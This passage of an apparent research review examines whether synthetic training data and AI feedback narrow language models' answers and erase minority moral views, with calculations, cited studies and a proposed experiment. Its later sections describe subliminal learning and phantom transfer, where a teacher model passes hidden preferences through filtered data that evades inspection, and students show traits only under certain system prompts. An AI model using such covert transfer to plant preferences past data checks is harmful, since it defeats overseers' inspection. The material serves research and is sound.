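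The paper gives several reasons for doubt. Users usually tell a multilingual model which language to use, and this keeps small languages from vanishing through chance alone. With enough real data, the distributions may stabilise. Apparent collapse could also be a symptom of the wider gap in resources. The paper's strongest argument is its reply to Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. That estimate assumes a huge stock of text, which many languages don't have. The same point applies to feedback. If few people can judge answers in a language, a developer has more reason to use a model as the judge, and fewer people will notice when its judgements are wrong.

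### The case for choosing values deliberately

A sceptic can object that developers choose which values an assistant should express, and never aimed to preserve the proportions of the training data. Web text over-represents people who write a lot online and contains plenty of cruelty. Developers don't want an assistant that endorses slavery as often as old books do. A narrower range of answers may be what they intended.

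Written principles could protect minority views better than imitating a majority. A developer can instruct the judge to favour answers that mention a serious dissenting position when it affects a person's decision. For the family asking about organ donation, the judge would then prefer the answer that explains both views of death. As the calculation with the balanced answer shows, reward training could strongly reinforce this preference. A view held by one person in a hundred could then appear in nearly every relevant reply, far more often than in the original text.

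Human judges don't guarantee diversity either. They too are a selected group, and OpenAI's instruction-tuned models moved towards the opinions of the company's judges. Judges also disagree with each other, at a rate of 37 percent in one early project that Xiao and colleagues cite, and the standard formula sharpens their disagreement just as it sharpens a model's. A panel with no Orthodox Jews may never notice that an answer about organ donation omits Orthodox Jewish views, whereas a model might flag the omission if instructed to check for it.

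Wyllie and colleagues found some experimental support for deliberate intervention, although only for image models. They sampled more data than they needed and filled each training batch as evenly as possible across groups and labels. This reduced the gaps between groups on the coloured digits and CelebA. It did not improve fairness on FairFace, because the first generator had failed to produce adequate pictures of most racial groups.

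The FairFace result also shows a limit of written principles. A judge can promote a minority view only if the view appears among the answers it compares, so no instruction to the judge can directly restore a view that the model writing those answers no longer produces. The principles must also cover the view, either specifically or in terms general enough for the judge to recognise it. They will probably cover well-known religious disputes but may miss an unfamiliar objection from a small community, and content of that kind makes up most of the value-relevant tail.

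The sceptics are right that AI feedback can be better for minorities than human feedback, because the outcome depends on the instructions, the penalty weight and the range of answers. But a developer who leaves minority views out of the instructions can't count on training to preserve them.

### Successive production models

None of these studies tracks minority values across successive production models and traces a loss to AI feedback. The opinion surveys test production models but don't identify what caused their opinions. The multi-generation experiments control the cause, but they use small models and no reward training. Parikh's census compares successive releases, but its questions are about trees and painters, not moral views.

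Even a long series of releases with no further decline would be hard to interpret, because the decline could have happened before the series began. In the calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1, a view that 40 percent of judges share drops to 1.7 percent of answers in the first round of preference training. If people judge every later generation and each starts from a fresh base model, the view stays at 1.7 percent, so a comparison of recent assistants would show no change.

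## Can lost variety be recovered, and when is narrowing harmless?

A view that falls to 1.7 percent of an assistant's replies is still in the model, so a developer or a user may be able to bring it back. How hard that is depends on how far the loss has gone.

### Absent, buried and available views

| Condition | What a family asking about organ donation finds | What can bring the view back |
|---|---|---|
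| Absent: the model no longer represents the view | Even a question that names the Orthodox Jewish objection gets a wrong or empty answer | New training on human text, or documents supplied with the question |
| Buried: the model represents the view but rarely offers it | The model can explain the objection if the family names it, but seldom mentions it otherwise | Different prompts, many samples or different post-training |
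| Available: the model offers the view when asked | The first answer omits the objection, but "Does everyone agree?" brings it up | An ordinary follow-up question |

A view that is missing from everything the model writes is the hardest to restore. More sampling won't find it, and reward training can't reinforce it, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Real networks seldom give a sentence a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If an answer appears once in 100,000 replies and training makes eight attempts at each question, the answer turns up in about one of every 12,500 passes over that question. The developer has to notice that the view is missing and then supply it from outside the model.

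It may be good enough for a model to give a view only when asked, since no reply can mention everything, but this only helps users who suspect there is more to ask. A heart patient who needs to limit fluids and reads "Drink plenty of water" has no reason to ask about exceptions. And if the next model is trained on this model's replies to ordinary prompts, it may produce the view less readily or lose it.

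### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a prompt that brings out answers that a narrowed model can still produce but rarely does. Instead of requesting a joke about coffee, the user requests five jokes with a probability for each, and the software can then draw one according to those probabilities. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a stock joke when the user requests one joke but a varied list when the user requests a distribution.

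On poems, stories and jokes, the method made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as direct requests did. The team also measured the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model during post-training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, but with the method it stayed at around 30 percent. The model could therefore still produce about two thirds of the base model's variety, and most of what DPO seemed to remove was still in the model, though direct requests didn't bring it out.

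Human raters also noticed the difference when they scored pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their ratings suggest that asking only for a list produces part of the effect, and nearly all of it for jokes.

| Task | One reply per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

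*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from asking models for probabilities along with their answers on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the correct ones when the prompt asked only for all of them, and 87.2 percent when it also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4 percent without probabilities and 93.8 percent with them.

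None of these tests covered minority moral views. The method is also meant to recover the proportions of the pretraining text, so a view found in one document per hundred would rarely appear in a list of five answers. A variant of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety. But asking for rare answers can create new favourites, as it did with durian and rambutan in Parikh's census.

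The prompt can also determine whether a model's output is harmful or useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write competition mathematics questions, had a Qwen model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on sets of 1,000. Before fine-tuning, the small models averaged 32.8 percent on three mathematics tests. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6 percent and reduced scores in five of the six pairings of generator and small model. Questions from plain lists raised the average to 34.3 percent, and the best version of the new method raised it to 37.5 percent.

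### Why reward training buries good answers

Zhang and colleagues trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. They suggest that raters prefer familiar text, so that the reward for an answer $y$ becomes

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

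$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor makes a difference. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, as in the earlier example, where squaring turned a 90/10 split into 98.8/1.2.

The team tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure familiarity. This supports their explanation, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often familiar. The estimate also doesn't directly give the exponent, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

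*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective narrows output even without biased raters. In the ideal solution from the earlier calculation, training multiplies the starting odds of two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards. At a penalty weight of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, as they usually are for two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the odds don't change, so a model that starts at 99 to 1 stays there at any penalty weight. In both cases the ideal solution puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so an algorithm that reaches it perfectly still produces a narrow model. The paper's claim is limited to common settings, although its title suggests otherwise.

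*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. It proves that training with the penalty leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give, and concludes that the model can't collapse. Both results are correct, because the proof only rules out a probability of zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that good answers can still become very unlikely. An answer with a probability of one in 43 million satisfies the proof, but users would almost never see it.

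GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which takes a good answer that the starting model already favours and raises the rewards of other good answers until all are equally likely in the target distribution. If two equally good answers start at 99 to 1, the rare one needs a bonus of $\beta \ln 99$, or 0.46 when the weight $\beta$ is 0.1. They report greater variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

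Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL divergence. Training implicitly minimises this measure of distance, which lets a model neglect parts of its target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends using other measures. GX-Chen and colleagues found that replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL, which swaps the two distributions being compared, doesn't by itself produce a varied target.

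Giving each answer an equal share suits alternative solutions to a mathematics problem, but with opinions it would hide how many people hold each view, and someone would still have to decide which answers count as good.

### Rewarding variety directly

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes variety part of the reward. The model writes eight replies to each request, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. A reply's diversity score is the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is quality multiplied by diversity. For example, if two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug" and the other two differ from them and from each other, the "bug" jokes each score two thirds for diversity and the others each score 1.

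The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on two Llama models. The first two columns of figures show the number of distinct answers on a test of open-ended requests, and the last two show the percentage of quality comparisons each model won, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Quality, 8B | Quality, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
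| None beyond the released assistant | 5.28 | 2.95 | 31.9 | 44.6 |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 2.31 | 48.7 | 73.3 |
| Reward for quality times diversity | 5.49 | 4.26 | 55.2 | 80.4 |

The training increased variety without reducing measured quality. Before it, the larger model recommended Amazon all four times to someone shopping for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it suggested Bellroy twice, and Fossil and Coach once each.

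The classifier has to compare meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, models earned that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

A simple calculation shows what this kind of reward could do for a minority view. Suppose there are only two answers, the majority's has share $p$, and the reward model gives them quality scores $q_A$ and $q_B$. Ignoring the penalty, the shares stop changing when both answers earn the same:

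$$q_A(1-p) = q_B\,p$$

If the minority's answer has half the quality score of the majority's, it settles at one third of the replies, whereas ordinary reward training with a low penalty weight would nearly eliminate it. But an answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however rare it is.

*MaD-RL* (2026) describes a method that can preserve chosen proportions, such as a 90/10 split. The developer specifies how often each answer should appear, the software counts how often it appears among the model's attempts, and the reward moves the model towards the target. The right proportions are obvious for coin tosses, but for moral views someone has to choose which population the model should match.

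### Going back to base models and human text

A developer who has kept the base model can repeat post-training with broader data or a different reward. This can restore variety that the first post-training suppressed, though the resulting model may be less capable, like the varied but less accurate RL-Zero models.

If the base model's training text also lacked the view, the developer needs human documents that express it. Adding a missing answer can take very little data once someone knows what it is, as Fortier and colleagues showed with their sandwich metaphor. But repeating a sentence about organ donation wouldn't teach a model the reasons behind the Orthodox position or the disagreements among rabbis. Those are in the source texts, so a developer who deletes rare documents after training loses the material needed for the repair.

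### When one answer is enough

Variety has no value in itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much of it makes replies random and unhelpful. The answer to 17 times 24 should be 408 every time. Consistency matters even more for refusals. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests to explain how to make a nerve agent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one explanation.

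Varying the method can help even when a problem has only one correct answer. In tests on competition mathematics, Li and colleagues' diversity reward raised the single-attempt success rate by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correctness alone. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs, where repeated attempts are useful only if they follow different lines of reasoning.

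| Request | Does it matter if every reply is the same? | What a good reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplication | No | The correct result |
| Instructions for a nerve agent | No, and exceptions are dangerous | A refusal |
| The name of a tree | Hardly, unless the answers become training data | Any tree |
| Whether a patient on a ventilator is dead if their brain has irreversibly stopped functioning | Yes, if the reply gives only one side | Both positions and the reasons for them |
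| How much to drink in a heatwave | Yes, if the reply omits heart and kidney patients | The exception, or a question about the user's health |

More varied sampling is a poor remedy for the last two cases. If 5 percent of replies mention the danger to heart patients, 95 percent still leave it out. It would be better for every reply to include the warning, even if the replies were otherwise identical. A diversity score therefore doesn't show whether narrowing is harmful.

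Narrowing is harmless when the missing answers are wrong, dangerous or no more useful than the ones that remain. It does harm when a missing answer would change someone's decision and that person wouldn't know to ask for it. Contested moral questions and advice to people in unusual circumstances often meet both conditions.

### Several models instead of one

If models differ, users could find a view missing from one by consulting another. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington examined whether differences between models also slow collapse. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round, the models generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models for training.

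A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but over all ten rounds a group of four had the lowest average perplexity on real Wikipedia text. The group of sixteen started badly because each of its models had little data, then improved. With larger models, a group of sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but barely changed which group size was best.

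Perplexity on Wikipedia measures population risk, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of models preserves rare ideas. Part of the benefit may also come from each model in a larger group training on less generated text. Hodel and West accept that this plays a role, but found that no single factor explained the whole result. They think models also benefit from one another's text because it contains things they have not learned.

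A large number of products doesn't guarantee this benefit. The study measures diversity by an effective number of models,

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_m w_m \ln w_m\Big)$$

where $w_m$ is each model's share. Sixteen models with equal shares count as sixteen. If one model wrote 90 percent of all AI text and ten others wrote 1 percent each, the effective number would be about 1.7. Even that would be too high for models that had learned from the same teacher, because the formula treats every model as fully distinct.

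In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to count claims instead of models. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results scored 3,110.

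The upward trend is evidence against a general decline in variety. It is consistent with Patel and colleagues' finding that different companies' models are growing more alike, because each model can cover more facts even as the models' coverage becomes more similar. However, the score also counts false claims, so invented details would raise it. Wright and colleagues also left out very obscure topics, where a loss of rare content would be most likely.

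Letting a model read search results before it answers raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600. Search is another way of returning to human text, and it can supply views the model lacks. The benefit was larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results, including the United States. For five of eight other countries, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true for none. The total number of claims can therefore grow while local knowledge remains poorly represented. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of search may disappear if models come to write most of the pages.

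### When people write with models

Search results and fresh training data protect rare views only if human writing remains more varied than model output. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites research showing that a lack of variety in models' output makes people's writing less creative when they use those models. A 2024 article by Doshi and Hauser in *Science Advances*, listed in the references of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), reports that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". Each writer may benefit from a good suggestion, but if thousands receive the same one, their texts grow more alike in a way no single writer would notice.

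The same could happen with opinions. Wright and colleagues cite *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) as evidence that models' output influences people.

Such influence weakens the protection that human data gives. In the earlier calculation with half human text and half sharpened model output, a rare answer fell from 10 percent to 5.1 percent of the training data. Now suppose that human writers take a share $c$ of their answers from the model's suggestions. The rare answer's frequency in human text is then

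$$(1-c)\,p + c\,s$$

where $p$ is its original frequency and $s$ its share in the model's output. If writers take 30 percent of their answers from the model, the rare answer settles at 3.6 percent of the training data, and if they take 70 percent, at 1.5 percent. The developer would still count half of the data as human.

This calculation assumes that people keep their own opinions when they write without a model, so the rare answer never disappears. If models also changed what people believe, $p$ would fall, and human writing would do less to preserve the rare answer. A view that lost a tenth of its supporters with each generation of models would have about a third of them left after ten generations.

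These figures are illustrative. The size of the real effect on moral views is unknown and depends largely on how people use the tools. A rabbi who has a model polish an article on brain death still supplies the argument, but a student who asks a model for arguments about brain death may never come across the rabbi's. Writing assistance could even increase the variety of published text if it helps people publish views they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

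Developers will have trouble filtering out this influence. Detectors such as the one in the Pew study identify AI-written text, so they miss ideas that people took from a model and put into their own words. Text from before ChatGPT's release largely avoids the problem, but it can't include a community's response to a medical treatment or moral question that arose later.

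## What evidence would tell benign use from harmful narrowing?

Most findings so far are compatible with both benign use and harmful narrowing, because few researchers designed their studies to decide between them. But people who doubt that model collapse matters in practice should expect different results from the same tests than people who worry about it.

### What each side predicts

| Observation | If synthetic data is harmless | If it narrows models harmfully |
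|---|---|---|
| Loss on rare human text as the synthetic share rises (tail risk) | Stays level or falls along with the average loss | Rises, even if the average loss falls |
| Minority answers over several generations, with fresh human text each time | Stay close to their level in models trained on human text alone | Drop well below that level, perhaps in the first generation |
| Prompts for a view the model doesn't volunteer | A simple follow-up question works in every generation | Later generations need the view named, and eventually describe it wrongly |
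| Rare cases, in models with equal average scores | Equal scores | Lower scores for models with more synthetic data |
| Rare skills as the amount of training data grows | Continue to appear | Appear late or never |

The last row comes from *A Tale of Tails*, whose theory also predicts that cutting off a distribution's tail makes a model lose some skills. The row on prompting distinguishes absent views from buried or available ones.

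People have to choose the rare text for these tests, because a random sample of it would include too many misprints and too much spam.

### A partial test with rare facts

*AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) comes close to the comparison of rare cases in the table, though for facts rather than values. It compares three ways of turning 6.7 million Wikipedia articles into synthetic text. Two are established rephrasing methods: WRAP, which rewrites passages in several styles, and the five prompts behind Nemotron-CC. In the third, the team's own atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis (AFCS), a model lists the individual facts in an article and then writes text around each one.

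The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model on 20 billion tokens of each kind. They then asked the models questions about people and things, grouped by each subject's monthly page views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Monthly page views | Before the extra training | WRAP | Nemotron-CC prompts | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
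| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

All three kinds of synthetic text improved the model's knowledge of less popular subjects, which supports the sceptics. Some of the gain presumably came from training on more Wikipedia material, whether or not it was rephrased, so the comparison with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing.

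The comparison between methods supports the case that narrowing is harmful. In a sample of facts from the articles, WRAP's text contained 73 percent, the Nemotron-CC text 77 percent and the AFCS text 85 percent. In articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP kept only 61 percent. The rephrasing methods tended to drop minor people and places and single rows of tables, and to shorten exact dates to years. AFCS beat them by nearly 6 points in the two least-viewed groups but had no clear advantage for the most popular subjects. In a test of popular subjects alone, it would have ranked behind the Nemotron-CC prompts.

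Wang and colleagues caution that a model may not learn a fact that appears in its training text, and that their results don't prove that better coverage caused the better answers. Page views are also a rough measure of rarity, since every model did better on the least-viewed group than on the next-least-viewed group.

A researcher could adapt their coverage check to opinions by listing the positions in a set of articles on brain death, having a model rephrase the articles, and counting how many positions still appear with their reasons intact.

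The study also shows how sampling many answers to the same question can help distinguish knowledge a model rarely produces from knowledge it lacks. On a separate set of short factual questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model's first answer was right only 4 percent of the time, but at least one of 64 sampled answers was right for 30 percent of the questions. With AFCS, these figures rose to 6 and 38 percent. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but guessing is less of a problem when an answer must explain a moral position and the reasons for it.

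### The matched experiment

The decisive experiment would compare models that differ only in the amount and type of synthetic text in their training data. It could run as follows:

1. Before training any model, the researchers choose the questions and survey people to learn how common each answer is.
2. They train one group of models on human documents alone. In the other groups, synthetic text made from the same documents replaces a third, two thirds or all of the tokens. Rephrased text and newly written textbooks get separate groups.
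3. Each group's models write the synthetic text for that group's next generation. The researchers add fresh human text, except in the fully synthetic groups, and train the next models from scratch.
4. Every model receives the same post-training, and the researchers test it both before and after.

Kang and colleagues have already done most of the second step. They trained models with exactly these shares, and at least five variants for each condition, but they stopped after one generation and judged the models by average loss. If they still have the models, they could measure the loss on rare human text without training new ones.

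Niklaus and colleagues offer another starting point. For each standard training mix, they took the original half and the rephrased half from the same collection of pages, so that a difference between sources wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of rephrasing. They also published their prompts and software, and tested some of their findings on models with 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters.

Combining three synthetic shares with two types of text gives six groups, and a group trained only on human text makes seven. Five generations, with four training runs per group in each, would take 140 runs. That is manageable, at least for small models, since Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. But a model with one billion parameters may be unable to explain the Orthodox Jewish view of brain death whatever its training data. Researchers could test such questions by training a larger open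 model further, as the Tencent team did, although that would show how an existing model forgets a view rather than whether a new one learns it.

Training each generation from scratch matches commercial practice. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model that began from its predecessor's parameters. The experiment also needs fresh human text, because sceptics rightly call training without it unrealistic.

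Post-training has to be the same because it can have such a large effect. In the earlier calculation, a penalty weight of 0.1 turned a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 split, and a difference of that size between two groups would hide any effect of pretraining data. A companion experiment would keep pretraining the same and train copies of one base model on either human-written or model-written answers to the same questions. Parikh proposes a small version, fine-tuning an open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the panel's favourite word, "serendipity". If the word became a favourite only with those examples, they would be the cause.

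The human survey has to come first for two reasons. Researchers who choose questions after seeing the models' answers could pick, even unintentionally, the views that happened to disappear. Human answers are also getting harder to collect, and Schaeffer's team suspected that paid workers had used language models. Measuring a view held by 2 percent of people to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 respondents. The researchers should also count how many training documents express the view, because a model can't lose a view that its human data never contained.

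Models trained with synthetic text need to be compared with models trained only on human text in two ways. Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens shows what a developer gains or loses by using synthetic text. Comparing models with the same average loss shows whether synthetic text shifts learning away from rare cases. The two comparisons could give different results, because a model that learns faster from rephrased text might handle rare cases worse than a human-only model with the same average loss, yet better than a human-only model trained on the same number of tokens. In that case, avoiding synthetic data would not help the people who depend on rare content.

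### Why comparing released models isn't enough

Comparing released models whose developers used different amounts of synthetic data would be much cheaper. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI pretrained without synthetic text, would be an obvious candidate. But released models also differ in size, post-training, sampling settings and reasoning, and the One-Word Census shows that each of these differences can be large.

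Three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released on the same day scored between 1.60 and 1.99 bits in the census, a gap nearly half as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-6.1 Sol. Size also matters, since the apparent trend towards conformity in newer models was no longer clear once Parikh compared models of similar size.

Post-training alone can explain a gap as wide as the one between the two DeepSeek models built on the same base. Sampling settings can have a similar effect. The open model WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits, the fifth-highest in the panel, but at a requested temperature of 0 its score fell to 0.94, the lowest. Written reasoning made 22 of 25 models more conventional.

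The setup used to run a model can also affect its score. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran a compressed version himself, but 1.90 bits through a commercial service. The two versions' most common answers matched in only 58 of 96 categories.

Any of these differences could hide an effect of synthetic data or be mistaken for one. Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate these effects, because the newest models also tend to have the most post-training, and developers seldom disclose how much of their training data is synthetic.

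### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a minority answer makes up 2 percent of one model's replies to a question and 1 percent of another's. A researcher who samples only a few replies from each will usually miss the difference. The number of replies needed from each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5 percent when the models don't differ, and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 2 to 1 percent,

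$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.0196+0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

| Fall in the minority answer's share | Replies needed per model and question |
|---|---|
| 40 to 20 percent | 80 |
| 10 to 5 percent | 430 |
| 2 to 1 percent | 2,300 |
| 1 to 0.5 percent | 4,700 |
| 0.1 to 0.05 percent | 47,000 |

An ordinary benchmark takes one or a few answers per question, so it can't detect such a fall, and the census wasn't designed to. With eight replies per prompt, an answer with a 2 percent share is missing 85 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent share 92 percent of the time. Collecting 2,300 replies to each of the 96 census prompts would take about 221,000 replies per model, nearly three times as many as Parikh collected from all 105 models together.

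Pooling questions reduces the number of replies needed per question. With 200 questions that each have a minority answer at around 2 percent, about 12 replies per question are enough to detect whether these answers have become half as common on average. But the average can hide the complete loss of a few views. Testing the 200 questions separately at the 5 percent level would produce about ten false alarms, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them would require about 6,000 replies per question. A sensible compromise is to pool the questions first, then collect thousands of new replies to the few that look suspicious.

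If a model's parameters are public and the answers are short, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. Parikh did this with the open base models. This doesn't work for a view that can be worded in countless ways, so someone has to read the replies, and in practice a model will do most of the reading. When the view is this rare, that model's mistakes greatly increase the number of replies needed. If it correctly flags 90 percent of the replies that express the minority view but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, the number rises from 2,300 to about 6,500.

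Two training runs on identical data will produce slightly different models, so thousands of replies can show that two models differ but not that synthetic data caused the difference. If the minority share has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between such runs, the experiment needs at least four runs per group to detect a one-point fall, however many replies the researchers collect, which is why the matched experiment above includes four.

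With 300 replies per model, a study would miss, about five times out of six, a fall from 2 to 1 percent in the share of replies expressing a view. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that the view has survived.

### Why inspecting the training data isn't enough

Checking the synthetic text for rare views would catch some problems, such as the facts that WRAP left out. But it could miss others, because a model can also pick up a preference from data that doesn't appear to contain it (subliminal learning).

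*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment by Cloud et al. (2025), who told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the cat, although it had never seen the teacher's instructions.

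Cloud et al. found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that when both models start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's, which can transfer unrelated traits.

Later experiments largely support this condition for strong effects. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words. A student with the same base model improved at this task by 16.8 percentage points after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A Nemotron student reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

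However, a shared base isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
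|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 percent | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47 percent | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, pretraining data in the same order | 16 percent | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19 percent | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 percent | 2.5 |

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they concluded that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With about 25,800 number sequences, their fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite only 3 percent of the time, against 87 percent for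 a student with the smallest add-on. But other ways of restricting how freely a model fits its data also strengthened the effect, as did training on more distinct examples. Feng and colleagues report that full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on to produce the effect. Commercial datasets are that large, although they don't usually come from a teacher with a single, exaggeratedly strong preference.

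The number sequences are artificial, but two variants are closer to real training. In one of them, phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the thing it favours. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces in the text that people and models can often spot, so careful inspection could catch some of these cases.

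In the other variant, researchers give the teacher biased instructions and use it only to select pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset. They keep the pairs that these instructions make it favour most, and this selection alone can pass on the bias. A model that filters human text could therefore influence the next model without adding any synthetic text.

Inspection is even less useful when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them to match the probabilities that a teacher with a preference for a particular animal gave to each next token. The students acquired the preference even though the teacher had written none of the text and filters had removed words related to the animal. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training.

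These experiments show students gaining a preference, usually one that researchers had deliberately exaggerated. None shows a minority view disappearing. A teacher that strongly favours majority answers might pass on that tendency in the same way, but nobody has tested this. The risk is highest when a model learns from its own earlier checkpoint or from a sibling with the same base, and much lower when a developer pretrains a model from scratch on text from several unrelated models.

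The experiments also show how a test can miss a change in the finished model. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. In one version, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of replies under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under a prompt that called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues found student models that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. A test for lost moral views should therefore use several system prompts, ask both direct and everyday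 questions, and cover similar views.

### What developers could publish

| Disclosure | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| The synthetic share at each training stage, by type | Compare losses with the amount and kind of synthetic text |
| Which models wrote, rated or selected the data, and their base models | Judge whether subliminal learning is likely |
| Sampling temperature and filters used to produce the text | Estimate how strongly it was sharpened |
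| Checkpoints after each training stage | Find the stage at which an answer becomes rare |
| Results on rare cases, with the number of replies | Judge whether the test could have detected a loss |
| Default sampling and reasoning settings | Repeat the tests under the same conditions |

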